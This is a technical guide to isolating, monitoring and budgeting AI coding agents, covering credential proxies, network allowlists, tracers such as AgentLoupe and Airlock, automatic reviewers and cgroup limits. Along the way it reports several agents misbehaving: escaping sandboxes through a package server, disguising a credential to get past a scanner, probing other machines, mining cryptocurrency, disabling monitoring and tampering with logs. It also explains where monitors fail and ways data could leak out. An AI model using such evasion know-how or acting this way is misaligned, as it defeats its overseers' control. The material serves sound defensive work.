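Pirch and colleagues propose that each component of an agent have no credentials unless someone explicitly grants them. Often the agent can use a service without holding its key. simedw gives the agent a placeholder key only to keep programs from crashing when they look for one. When a request leaves the sandbox, a proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key, which is stored outside. NVIDIA recommends the same approach, and *Caging the Agents* uses a credential proxy for its healthcare agents, with a separate allowlist for each agent.

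A credential proxy stops an agent from copying a key but not from misusing it, because the agent can still make any request to which the proxy will add the key. If the key permits deleting a database, the agent can delete the database. The proxy therefore needs rules about which operations to allow, as well as which destinations. simedw's proxy can read the requests, so it can let an agent read public repositories and refuse writes to private ones.

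The proxy also has to identify which run is making a request. simedw issues each run a token that identifies the customer and lists the run's permissions, such as which sites it may contact and which models it may use. The agent can read this token and could leak it, but the risk is tolerable because the token soon expires and permits little. Cowork's virtual machine likewise gets a single-session token with reduced rights, and revoking it doesn't affect the user's own login.

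Giving several runs the same key is convenient, but the key must then have every permission that any of them needs. The logs can't show which run made a request, and revoking the key cuts off access for all of them.

### Shared services extend the sandbox

A sandbox with no internet connection may still reach a machine that has one. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation reached the internet by exploiting the package server that was supposed to make direct access unnecessary. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) draws the general lesson that an allowlist gives the agent the network access of any allowed destination it can take over. People usually judge an allowlist entry by what data could leave through it, but they should also check what that machine can contact, directly or through other machines.

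A package server is a typical shared service that runs complicated software, accepts requests from every sandbox and downloads from the internet. GitLab advises builders to secure any internal service that untrusted code can reach as though it faced the public internet. Installing packages only requires downloading files, so the server can refuse clients' requests to use administrative functions or renew tokens. The server itself should be able to connect out only to the registries it fetches packages from, so that an agent that takes it over can't use it to reach the rest of the internet.

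OpenAI has since added a second layer of network controls in the wider cluster of machines, independent of the one at the sandbox. It does not allow high-risk runs to access the internet, either directly or through another service, except for a cached copy for specific workflows.

A shared service can also connect sandboxes to each other. If one run can write something that another can read, the two are not isolated, even if each has its own virtual machine. OpenAI's agents left each other messages on the package server, at first by using the shared credential they had been given. A test result is less reliable if the agent could have copied the answer from another run, and a planted instruction that reaches one agent can spread to others.

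The connection can be a tool that nobody thinks of as part of the sandbox. After the February exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in the company's Slack, a workplace chat service, to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the staff added a distinctive string of text to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

Making a package server read-only stops agents from uploading data to it, but they may still be able to send data out through their download requests. Many servers fetch a package from the public registry the first time someone requests it. An agent could request nonexistent packages with data encoded in their names, and the server would pass those names on to the registry. To prevent this, the server can check each request against its own copy of the registry's index and refuse unknown names.

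### What an agent can learn from inside

Information also gets into a sandbox through its settings. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on AISI's research platform. They blocked all outside access except through internal proxies to language models, and asked the agent to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there.

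| What the agent learned | Where it found it |
| --- | --- |
| The organisation's name | Domain names in the network settings and in certificates |
| An employee's full name | A username in the container's DNS settings |
| The cloud provider and type of hardware | Hardware identifiers and system version strings |
| How AISI routes and authenticates model requests | The agent's own configuration files |
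| A timeline of some of AISI's research | Over 1,000 names of fine-tuned models, returned by one API call |

AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, and the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information. In one round, AISI added a proxy that gave the agent dummy keys and addresses to hide the real ones. The agent bypassed the proxy by connecting directly to other services, and read AISI's domain name in their certificates. According to NeuralTrust, a security company that summarises AISI's full paper, AISI then added firewall rules that forced all of the agent's outside traffic through the proxy. simedw's design starts from a similar rule.

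The list of model names apparently leaked through a service that the agent was supposed to use, so blocking other routes wouldn't have stopped it. To prevent this, the service would have to show each run only the models that the run needs.

This agent was told to look around, so the experiment shows what an agent can find but doesn't measure how often agents look without being told to. Agents with other goals do sometimes look. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) tested coding agents on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. In an early set-up, an agent appears to have downloaded a scorecard or related material from outside. The researchers closed the gap with a proxy that allowed connections only to OpenAI's services. For the follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*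 (2026), they also kept the game's real identifier out of everything the agent could see, including environment variables and the game server's responses.

Evaluators care about identifying details in a sandbox because a model that recognises a test may behave differently, for example by deliberately doing badly. AISI warns that removing all of them may not help, since an unusually empty environment is itself a clue. A company with a coding agent has less to hide, as the repository probably contains the company's name anyway. But staff usernames and a map of internal servers would help an attacker, and the agent could include them in a request to an outside service.

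### Network rules for the coding agent

The agent that repairs failing tests needs access to only one network destination, a read-only mirror of the package registries, which is the company's own server with copies of public packages. The agent loop runs outside the microVM, so the sandbox needs no route to the model. The host copies the repository in before the run and copies the proposed change out afterwards, so the agent needs no password for the company's code server.

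Firewall rules outside the microVM should allow connections to the mirror's address and port and drop all other traffic, including DNS, IPv6 and any connection to the cloud's credential address, services on the host or other sandboxes. An installation script in a malicious package can then contact only the mirror.

The mirror should accept only download requests from the agent. It should refuse requests for names that aren't in its copy of the index, and make outgoing connections only to the registries it copies. Running the downloader on a separate machine would be safer, since the server that agents can reach would then need no internet connection.

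Each run gets its own token, which permits downloads from the mirror and expires when the run should have ended. The mirror has to verify the token's signature every time the token is used, because otherwise an agent might be able to change the rights written in it.

Some test suites call outside services, such as a payment company's API. The team should run a stand-in for the service inside the microVM, as many developers do for ordinary tests. If a stand-in won't work, requests should go through a proxy that adds a test-only key and allows only the operations the tests use. Before allowing the service's address, the team should check what data a stranger with their own account on the service could receive through it.

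## Monitoring: what to record, where to record it and who can stop the agent

An agent that can reach only one repository and one package mirror can still delete failing tests instead of fixing them, or install a package that searches the code for passwords. The file and network rules allow both, so the team also needs monitoring.

### What to record

Tool calls are the easiest thing to record because the runtime already handles each one. It can save the command the model proposed and the output that came back. Several commercial logging tools work this way, but *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they miss whatever the agent framework doesn't report. If a coding agent installs a package, the log contains the install command and its output, but not the files that the package's installation script read.

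A record of system calls does include those files, along with any programs the script started and connections it made. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) compares ways of collecting this record on Linux. An older facility, ptrace, hands each call to a separate monitoring program, and constantly switching between programs slows execution. eBPF runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, which can add much less delay.

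However, system calls don't show why a program made them. The same call to schedule a job could be part of what the user asked for or preparation for an attack.

| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calls | The commands the model proposed and their output | What a script does once it is running |
| System calls | Files opened, programs started and connections made, including by scripts | The request that led to them |
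| File changes | What the agent left behind | Files it only read, or created and then deleted |
| Connections | Destinations and times; contents too, if a proxy decrypts them | Activity that stays inside the sandbox |
| Written reasoning | The model's stated plan, sometimes before it acts | Anything the model doesn't write down |

Developers report that written reasoning is becoming a less dependable signal, so it should never be the only record.

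A useful log connects these records. In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) argue that operators need to know what the agent observed, the action it proposed, the policy decision, the tool that ran and the result. The paper presents a design without measurements, but the list works as a checklist. For a package installation, the log should contain the error message the agent read, the install command, the rule that allowed it, the programs that ran and the files that changed.

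### Tracing an action back to the conversation

*AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF to record an agent's system calls and its traffic with the model, reading outgoing messages before encryption and incoming messages after decryption. According to Bao and colleagues, it matches the system calls to the traffic by checking which process started which, how close together the events were, and whether their text is similar.

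This matching fails when the effect comes later. Suppose an agent schedules a job on the machine and finishes its work. An hour later, the operating system's scheduler starts the job. The agent didn't start that process and may no longer be running, so the job looks unrelated to the agent.

AgentLoupe instead labels the processes and files the agent touches. When the tracer recognises a new prompt in the traffic, it assigns a number to the process handling it. Any process that this one starts inherits the number. If a numbered process writes a file, the file gets the number too, and passes it to any process that later opens or runs the file. The scheduled job's network connection therefore carries the number of the conversation that created the job.

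Bao and colleagues tested this on a delayed job and on a case where one session planted an instruction in a project file that a later session followed. AgentLoupe traced both to their source. They also timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each five times. AgentLoupe added 4.5% to the time for reading a repository, 8.0% for writing code and 7.7% for compiling a program, while AgentSight added 1.7% to 4.5%.

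That overhead is modest, but two case studies can't show how reliable the labels are. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often AgentLoupe misses a link or labels something unrelated. Labels could also spread until they are too common to be useful. This kind of tracer copies decrypted traffic, which may include source code and keys, so its log needs at least as much protection as the repository.

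### Ordinary steps in a harmful sequence

Reviewers can easily misread even a complete record if they check it one line at a time. A coding agent normally reads configuration files and runs scripts that log in to databases. But if the agent found the password in a configuration file and nobody gave it permission to use the database, the two steps together are a problem.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this difficulty in a model that can work unattended for long periods. OpenAI gave its staff limited access to the model and, in one evaluation, asked it to improve a public benchmark for training small language models. The model was supposed to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's own instructions, which called for a public submission on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, it spent about an hour finding a weakness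 in the sandbox and then published its work.

In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation server. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner, so someone reading the whole session would have immediately understood what the scanner missed.

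OpenAI suspended access and built a monitor that examines the model's entire sequence of actions (the "trajectory"). If the sequence suggests that the model is getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to resume it. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

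That judgement is debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and only a timeout prevented this. In another, it logged in to other running machines without a good reason and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI gives no counts, and it notes that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, which is encouraging, but the monitoring could have missed some.

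A sequence of actions is harder to follow when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent's instructions come from the first, so a monitor that sees only the second agent's session will treat every instruction as authorised by a user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic reviewer that examines the task before the first agent hands it over, then reads the second agent's full list of actions before the results go back to the first agent.

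### Where the recorder can sit

A recorder inside the sandbox can capture the most detail about what the agent does, but it is also the least protected from the agent. An agent with administrator rights can switch it off or edit its files, and Abdollahi and colleagues cite audits in which agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. Sending each record out of the sandbox immediately helps, because the agent can then prevent later records but can't erase those already sent.

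In a process sandbox or an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles the agent's system calls, so a tracer on the host can record them. The agent would have to escape before it could interfere with the tracer. Much less of what happens inside a microVM is visible from the host, which is why customers' security software couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. A tracer can run inside the microVM, but code that takes over the microVM's kernel can tamper with the tracer.

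A proxy outside the sandbox records every connection that passes through it, regardless of which program made the connection. But Anthropic warns that if an agent follows a planted instruction to send data through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool outputs before they reach the model.

Recorders on the host also depend on the host staying secure. If an agent escapes from its virtual machine, it may be able to reach the log that recorded the escape.

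### Airlock

Airlock, designed by Abdollahi and colleagues, runs the agent in one virtual machine and keeps the recorder and the supervising software in a second, called the Airlock machine. The designers assume that the agent may take over its own machine's kernel and that the host may be hostile too. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, a processor feature, protects each machine's private memory from the other machine and from the host. The two machines communicate through shared memory that the host can't read.

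The agent's machine has two virtual devices, one for connections and one for files, and the Airlock machine operates both. The agent's machine has no network card or disk that it can use independently. When the agent opens a connection, the supervisor checks the destination and type of request, makes the connection itself and relays the data. When a program in the agent's machine opens a file, the Airlock machine checks the path against its own policy. An agent that controls its kernel can send any request, but it can't bypass these checks.

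The log records the policies in force, the decisions about files, the connections the agent opens, and the connections and address lookups that leave the Airlock machine. To save space, it combines the reads and writes on an open file into one record. Each record includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the one before it, so an old record that has been changed no longer matches the hash in the next record.

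By default, Airlock sends new records every two seconds to a ledger in Microsoft's cloud, where entries can be added but never changed or removed. Each entry has a size limit, so in busy periods some records reach the cloud only as a fingerprint and a count. Airlock also writes a record every ten seconds when nothing is happening, so an operator can tell an idle agent from a broken recorder.

Airlock holds each new encrypted web connection until the cloud ledger has stored its record, so an agent that later takes over the Airlock machine as well can add false records but can't hide that connection. It could hide the last few seconds of file activity, unencrypted web requests and address lookups, because Airlock lets these go ahead before their records are stored.

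Abdollahi and colleagues measured the cost by running the OpenClaw agent on 12 tasks, six times each.

| What they measured | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Average task in a single virtual machine | 85.7 s |
| Average task with Airlock's two machines | 91.4 s (7% longer) |
| Average task with the cloud ledger as well | 95.0 s (about 11% longer than with a single machine) |
| Local processing time per task, without the ledger | 33% longer |
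| Wait for the ledger | 0.26 s per new connection, with about 15 connections per task |
| Recording file activity | 0.07 s per task |
| Bulk data transfer between agent and supervisor | 51–70% slower |

The total time rises much less than the local processing time because the agent spends most of a task waiting for the model. A task that moves large amounts of data could slow down more. The timings are approximate because no commercial processor with the Arm feature was available, so the researchers used a development board that imitates it in software. They measured speed and checked that the system works, but their case for its security is based on an analysis of the design.

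Airlock doesn't protect against physical attacks, flaws in the processor or its firmware, or attacks that make the system unavailable. It can't determine whether the agent's output is correct or why the agent took a permitted action, and it doesn't close every covert channel. It also doesn't guarantee protection against misuse of a permitted service. Airlock's log would have recorded the file theft through Claude Cowork as an approved connection to Anthropic, and someone would still have had to recognise it as a theft.

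### Asking a person to approve each step

The obvious way to give a person control is to have the agent ask before it acts. Claude Code users approved about 93% of these requests in the earlier figures and 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

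The testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than a real developer, so the experiment may exaggerate the problem. But the low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start. People also start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in a mode that skips the prompts.

People oversee an agent better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Experienced users approve more actions automatically than new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often. A team should therefore probably ask its developers to approve the plan and the finished change, and use automated checks for the commands in between, because people get tired of reviewing them.

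### An automatic reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode gives this job to a second model, which reviews shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do damage outside the project. The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it reviews the action again with written reasoning, and the second decision replaces the first.

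The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something, and the output because it may contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer missed more overeager actions (those that go beyond what the user authorised) when it also received the explanations and output. It missed the fewest when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

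The full reviewer missed about 17% of the 52 real overeager actions it was tested on. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

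An outside test also found the worst results where permission was unclear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment that deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. The reviewer missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81%. The experiment concentrated on the hardest cases, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of 83%, but it does mean that figure won't hold for every kind of work.

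The reviewer still blocked 89% of the commands from the tester experiment, far more than people did. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so some of that difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

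Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without review because version control will show the changes later. Later review may come too late for the kind of files that Cohen and colleagues exploited, unless someone checks the changes before opening the project.

### When harmful actions are rare

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. A reviewer that catches 83% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones raises about 8 true alerts and 100 false ones a day. About one alert in 13 is real, and checking them all at five minutes each takes about nine hours.

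In practice the false-alarm rate may be higher. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.4% for its full reviewer on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, and 8.5% for the quick first decision alone.

| Reviewer | True alerts per day | False alerts per day | Total alerts for each true one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches 83%, flags 0.1% of harmless calls | 8 | 100 | 13 |
| Catches 83%, flags 0.4% (Anthropic's full reviewer) | 8 | 400 | 49 |
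| Catches 93%, flags 8.5% (Anthropic's first decision alone) | 9 | 8,500 | About 910 |

If p is the fraction of calls that are harmful, c the fraction of harmful calls that the reviewer catches, and f the fraction of harmless calls that it flags, then the share of alerts that are real is pc / (pc + (1 − p)f). When p is as small as 1 in 10,000, whether people can keep up with the alerts depends mostly on f, the false-alarm rate. Catching every harmful call would add fewer than two alerts a day, while halving the false-alarm rate from 0.1% would remove 50.

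The company can't just make the reviewer more lenient, because it would then miss more of the ten harmful calls. It is better to make false alarms less disruptive. When Claude Code's reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach, so a mistaken block usually leads to only one retry. A person needs to step in only for something more serious, such as a series of blocks in the same session.

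### From alert to stop

Detection delay is the time between a harmful act and the moment someone who can respond recognises it. An agent can send a key to a stranger in a single call, so even a short delay may be too long. OpenAI quickly closed its model's unauthorised GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

A person or program first has to sort the alerts, which security teams call triage. OpenAI now automates much of this in its research environment. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators with more computing power. OpenAI's earlier monitoring didn't cover every training and evaluation job in which models used tools. The company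 now says that safeguards must work as fast as the agents do.

An alert is useless if nobody acts on it, as OpenAI learned in July 2026. Whoever receives alerts should have the authority to stop an agent without first finding its owner or a manager. The decision is easier when a needless pause does little harm. Pausing an agent that is repairing a test wastes a few minutes, but pausing one that handles customers' payments could cause real trouble, so the two need different thresholds.

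Some stops should be automatic. Claude Code halts after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session and asks the user what to do. If it is running without a user, it ends the process. This limit matters because a blocked agent may keep looking for a way around the block, as OpenAI's model did with the scanner. Claude Code's reviewer is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside. A user who wants one of these has to run the command personally or leave auto mode.

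Ending the agent's process isn't always enough to stop its work. Sharma and Shah recommend cancelling requests in progress, revoking the agent's tokens, closing its sessions and writing a final record. A job the agent scheduled on the machine would still run after the process ended. Shutting down the whole microVM stops that job too, but not anything the agent has already started on another system.

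### Monitoring the coding agent

The test-repairing agent's loop runs outside the microVM, so the runtime can record each tool call in a log the agent can't reach. The firewall should record every connection attempt, and the package mirror should record every request, both under the run's own token. After the repair, comparing the repository with the original shows which files changed.

These records don't show what a package's installation script did inside the microVM. A kernel tracer inside the microVM can record this, though malicious code might interfere with it. The tracer should send out its records as events occur, along with a regular signal that it is still working. All the logs should go to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent, the microVM or its host change old ones. This gives the logs much of the protection Airlock provides, without special hardware.

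An automatic reviewer should read the developer's request and the sequence of tool calls so far. The system should pause the microVM if the tracer stops sending data, if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or if a program keeps trying to connect to anything other than the mirror. A single failed connection is probably a development tool checking for updates.

The pause should also suspend the run's token and alert an engineer on duty, who can resume or discard the repair. Outside working hours, the system can save the logs and discard a paused repair automatically, because the original repository is untouched and another run can start in the morning.

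## Limiting compute, time, money and the number of agents

Isolation and monitoring may not stop an agent that reruns a slow test suite all night while trying to fix a bug, but a time limit will. Resource limits have three purposes: to protect the host and its other users, to keep the bill predictable, and to restrict how long and how widely an agent can search for a way to do harm. A limit that serves one purpose may not serve the others. A runaway program can fill a server's memory in under a minute at almost no cost, so a spending cap wouldn't stop it. An agent looking for a weakness in its sandbox may need very little memory but many hours and millions of tokens.

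### Control groups

The Linux kernel limits the resources programs use through control groups, which are sets of processes that share limits. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's reference documentation, describes how these groups form a tree. Every process belongs to exactly one group, and any process it starts begins in the same group, so an agent can't get a larger allowance by starting more programs. A group within another can have tighter limits than its parent but never looser ones.

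| Resource | What happens at the limit |
| --- | --- |
| Processor time | The processes wait for the next period, usually a tenth of a second |
| Disk traffic | The kernel slows reads and writes to the permitted rate |
| Number of processes | Attempts to start another process fail |
| Memory, soft threshold | The kernel reclaims what memory it can and slows the processes down |
| Memory, hard threshold | The kernel kills a process, or the whole group if the operator has chosen that |

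Memory needs two thresholds because the kernel can't easily take it back. A program that can't get memory for its data may never finish, whereas waiting for the processor only delays it.

None of these limits covers how much data the agent stores, so the sandbox also needs a disk of fixed size. The agent must not be able to write to the files that set its control group's limits. If the host puts the whole microVM in a control group, the limits still hold even if the agent takes over the microVM's kernel. The host can also freeze or kill everything in the group at once, so the monitoring system can reliably pause a repair.

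### How unevenly agents use memory

Many operators give every sandbox the same cap. *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a system for training agents, limits each computer-using agent's container to 4 processors and 4 GB of memory. A uniform cap is easy to set, but coding agents use memory so unevenly that almost any value is too high or too low most of the time.

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured memory and processor use in 144 runs of Claude Code on software engineering tasks, with no limits on the containers. The agent program used a steady 185 MB or so of memory. Tests and package installations raised memory use to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and occasionally to 4 GB, usually for only a second or two. In the most extreme case, the peak was 15.4 times the average (4,060 MB compared with 264 MB). Average processor use was below 15% of one core, so a shared host will normally run out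 of memory before it runs out of processor capacity.

Peak memory use is also hard to predict. It ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks and was almost unrelated to the number of exchanges with the model. In at least 85% of the tasks, the agent ran the same test command three or more times in a row, and in one case it ran the command 56 times in a row. Some of these loops did not release memory from earlier attempts, so a limit high enough for the first attempt could kill the fifth. These measurements cover one agent program and one benchmark, but other agents that run test suites probably behave similarly.

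A hard limit near the average memory use would therefore kill ordinary test runs, while reserving the peak for every task would leave over 90% of the memory idle. In this experiment, the agent program ran inside the container, so killing the container would also have erased the agent's conversation with the model. If the agent program runs outside the sandbox, the conversation survives, and the agent can read that its tests ran out of memory and try running fewer at once.

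Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares six resource settings for the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks done in a shell. When each task's recommended allowance was both the guaranteed amount and the kill threshold, 5.8% of tasks failed because of the infrastructure. Tripling the allowance cut this to 2.1%, and removing the limit cut it to 0.5%.

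Raising the resource allowance to as much as three times the original changed the model's scores no more than chance could explain. With no limit, scores were 6 percentage points higher than under the strictest setting, because the agent could install large packages and use methods that need a lot of memory. Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount of resources and the kill threshold separately for each task.

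Zheng and colleagues propose finer control by giving each tool call its own control group. The agent can declare beforehand that a command needs a lot of memory. When memory runs short, the controller slows or freezes less important commands before killing any. If it kills one, it reports to the agent how much memory the command used. To test the slowing, the researchers replayed three recorded memory traces on a system with 1,100 MB of memory, though the traces together needed 1,233 MB. The kernel killed one of the three without the controller, but all three finished when it was used. The researchers haven't yet tested the controller with live agents.

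### Sharing a host

Suppose a host has 64 GiB of memory, and each task uses 0.5 GiB on average and 4 GiB at its peak. The host has room for 128 tasks at their average use, but only 16 if the operator guarantees each task its peak. The kernel accepts limits that add up to more than the host's memory (overcommitment), so an operator can start 128 tasks with 4 GiB limits and discover the problem only when too many peak at once.

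The safe number of tasks depends on how often their peaks coincide. In a rough model, each task uses about 0.43 GiB for 98% of the time and 4 GiB for the other 2%, which gives the average of 0.5 GiB. The model also assumes that tasks peak independently of one another.

| Tasks on the host | Share of the time in which they need more than 64 GiB |
| --- | --- |
| 16 | None |
| 64 | Less than one ten-millionth |
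| 100 | 1.5%, or nearly a minute in every hour |
| 128 | 47% |

On these assumptions, 64 tasks would be very safe, but real tasks may not be independent. If a scheduled job starts 64 repairs at once, many of them may reach their test suites at about the same time, and 11 simultaneous peaks are enough to exhaust the host. A malicious program can also keep its memory use at the limit.

DeepSeek's production system for training agents, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), pauses and resumes sandboxes to free resources for other work. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) schedules individual tool calls instead. An agent can't tell a delayed response from a slow model, so a proxy holds back any model response containing a heavy command until the host has enough spare capacity. If memory runs short, the system moves the memory of waiting sandboxes to disk and loads it back before their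 next command.

Li and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from three benchmarks on a 64-core server. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as a system that reserved each sandbox's full allowance, and its commands ran at close to normal speed.

Simple overcommitment was sometimes faster still, but it distorted the results. The researchers took programs that agents had written for AlgoTune, a benchmark in which they make code run faster, and scored the same programs again under each system. Simple overcommitment changed the scores by 77% on average, TideSand by 4%, and repeating the run with full reservations by 1%. Li and colleagues also adapted the controller from *AgentCgroup* and found that it performed much like simple overcommitment. They were testing their own version of a competing prototype, but they ran real commands, which the original test did not.

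An overloaded host could mislead the test-repairing agent too. A test with a time limit may fail there even though the code is correct, and the agent will then try to repair working code.

### Limits above the machine

Control groups don't count tokens or money. Sharma and Shah warn that an agent can use model time without limit while appearing idle to the operating system, since the model usually runs on another machine. The runtime or a proxy outside the sandbox therefore has to count this use and refuse further requests when the budget runs out.

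| Limit | What it restricts | What can still happen under it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wall-clock time | Everything in the sandbox, including forgotten background jobs | Fast damage |
| Tokens | How much the model reads and writes | Long-running scripts, which use no tokens |
| Tool calls | The number of steps the agent takes | One call that starts a script with thousands of steps |
| Requests to each service | Load on the service and repeated guessing | A single harmful request |
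| Spending | The total bill | Harm that costs little |
| Number of sub-agents | How many lines of search run at once | A long search by one agent |

Token limits also have to suit the model. In their Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard runs, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. A limit that gives Opus plenty of room could cut off Sonnet in the middle of ordinary work.

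Sub-agents can multiply quickly. If every agent can start five others, one agent can grow to 156 after three generations of sub-agents. Sub-agents should therefore draw on the budget of the agent that started them, as nested control groups stay within their parent's limits.

A system with a shared budget also has to reserve money before each request. If ten agents check the balance at the same moment and each finds one dollar left, together they can spend ten dollars. TideSand avoids the same mistake with processor time by counting commands it has just released, before measurements reflect them.

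Besides limiting each run, operators need to limit how many agents run at once, how many start in a day, and how much they spend in total, because a risk that is small in one run can be large across many. Suppose each run has a 1% chance of finding a way past some restriction. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 87% for 200 runs. The chance may be higher if agents can leave notes for one another on a shared service, since each run can then continue the search where the last one stopped. Limiting the rate of new runs also gives people more time to respond.

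### How much a ceiling holds an agent back

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, measures how much better agents do on hacking tasks with a larger token budget, up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

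A follow-up from the summer, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. In 80% of attempts, the best models could complete hacking tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. One simulated attack would take an expert around 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

As a rule of thumb, AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, and AISI has tested it only in hacking and software engineering. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. On a benchmark of health questions, extra tokens soon stopped helping.

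An agent looking for a way out of a sandbox can easily tell whether each attempt worked, so it can keep trying until it runs out of tokens. A low token ceiling therefore probably limits the search, especially if it is long and difficult. It won't stop an agent from finding a simple configuration mistake, which takes few tokens. Newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens than older ones, so a ceiling that works today will restrict later models less.

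The same limit also stops honest work, again starting with the longest tasks. In a safety test, the limit makes a model look less capable than it is. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could move it past a threshold for dangerous capability.

Operators can reduce this conflict by setting separate ceilings for testing and for use. The ceiling in testing should be generous, and the ceiling in use should be no higher than the one tested. If an evaluator gives a model 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a customer later allows it 50 million, the test result doesn't cover the customer's use.

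Irregular's measure of cost per success, which divides the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed, can help developers choose a budget. With a very small budget, the cost per success is high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens mainly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. For everyday use, a ceiling somewhat above the budget with the lowest cost per success should sacrifice little useful work.

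### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained ROME, an open-source coding agent. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported that the training servers were probing internal systems and producing traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining.

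The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder. But the alerts returned across several runs, so the team compared the alert times with the training records and found that the agent's own tool calls had produced the traffic. The agent had taken actions that none of its tasks called for. It had mined cryptocurrency on some of the GPUs (processors suited to training models) that the team had provided. In another case, it had opened a connection that could have given an outside machine access to a server.

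The matching times and logs are good evidence that the agent's commands were responsible, but they don't show why it issued them. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training but doesn't show that mining helped the agent earn a higher score. The account comes from the developers themselves and gives no figure for the computing time lost.

The agent mined cryptocurrency on hardware that the team had already allocated. A quota on GPU time would have limited the loss but not prevented the mining, because mining and training use up the quota at the same rate. The team learned of the problem from the firewall, not from the agent's compute use. A strict egress allowlist could have blocked the mining traffic. A sandbox also shouldn't have a GPU if its task doesn't need one.

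Unusual resource use can still help reveal misuse. Coding agents normally leave the processor mostly idle, so an hour of full use with no test suite running should trigger an alert. A program that mines cryptocurrency slowly could avoid this alert, but it would also take less compute.

### Budgets for the coding agent

The test-repairing agent could start with these limits:

| Resource | Limit for one repair | Reason |
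| --- | --- | --- |
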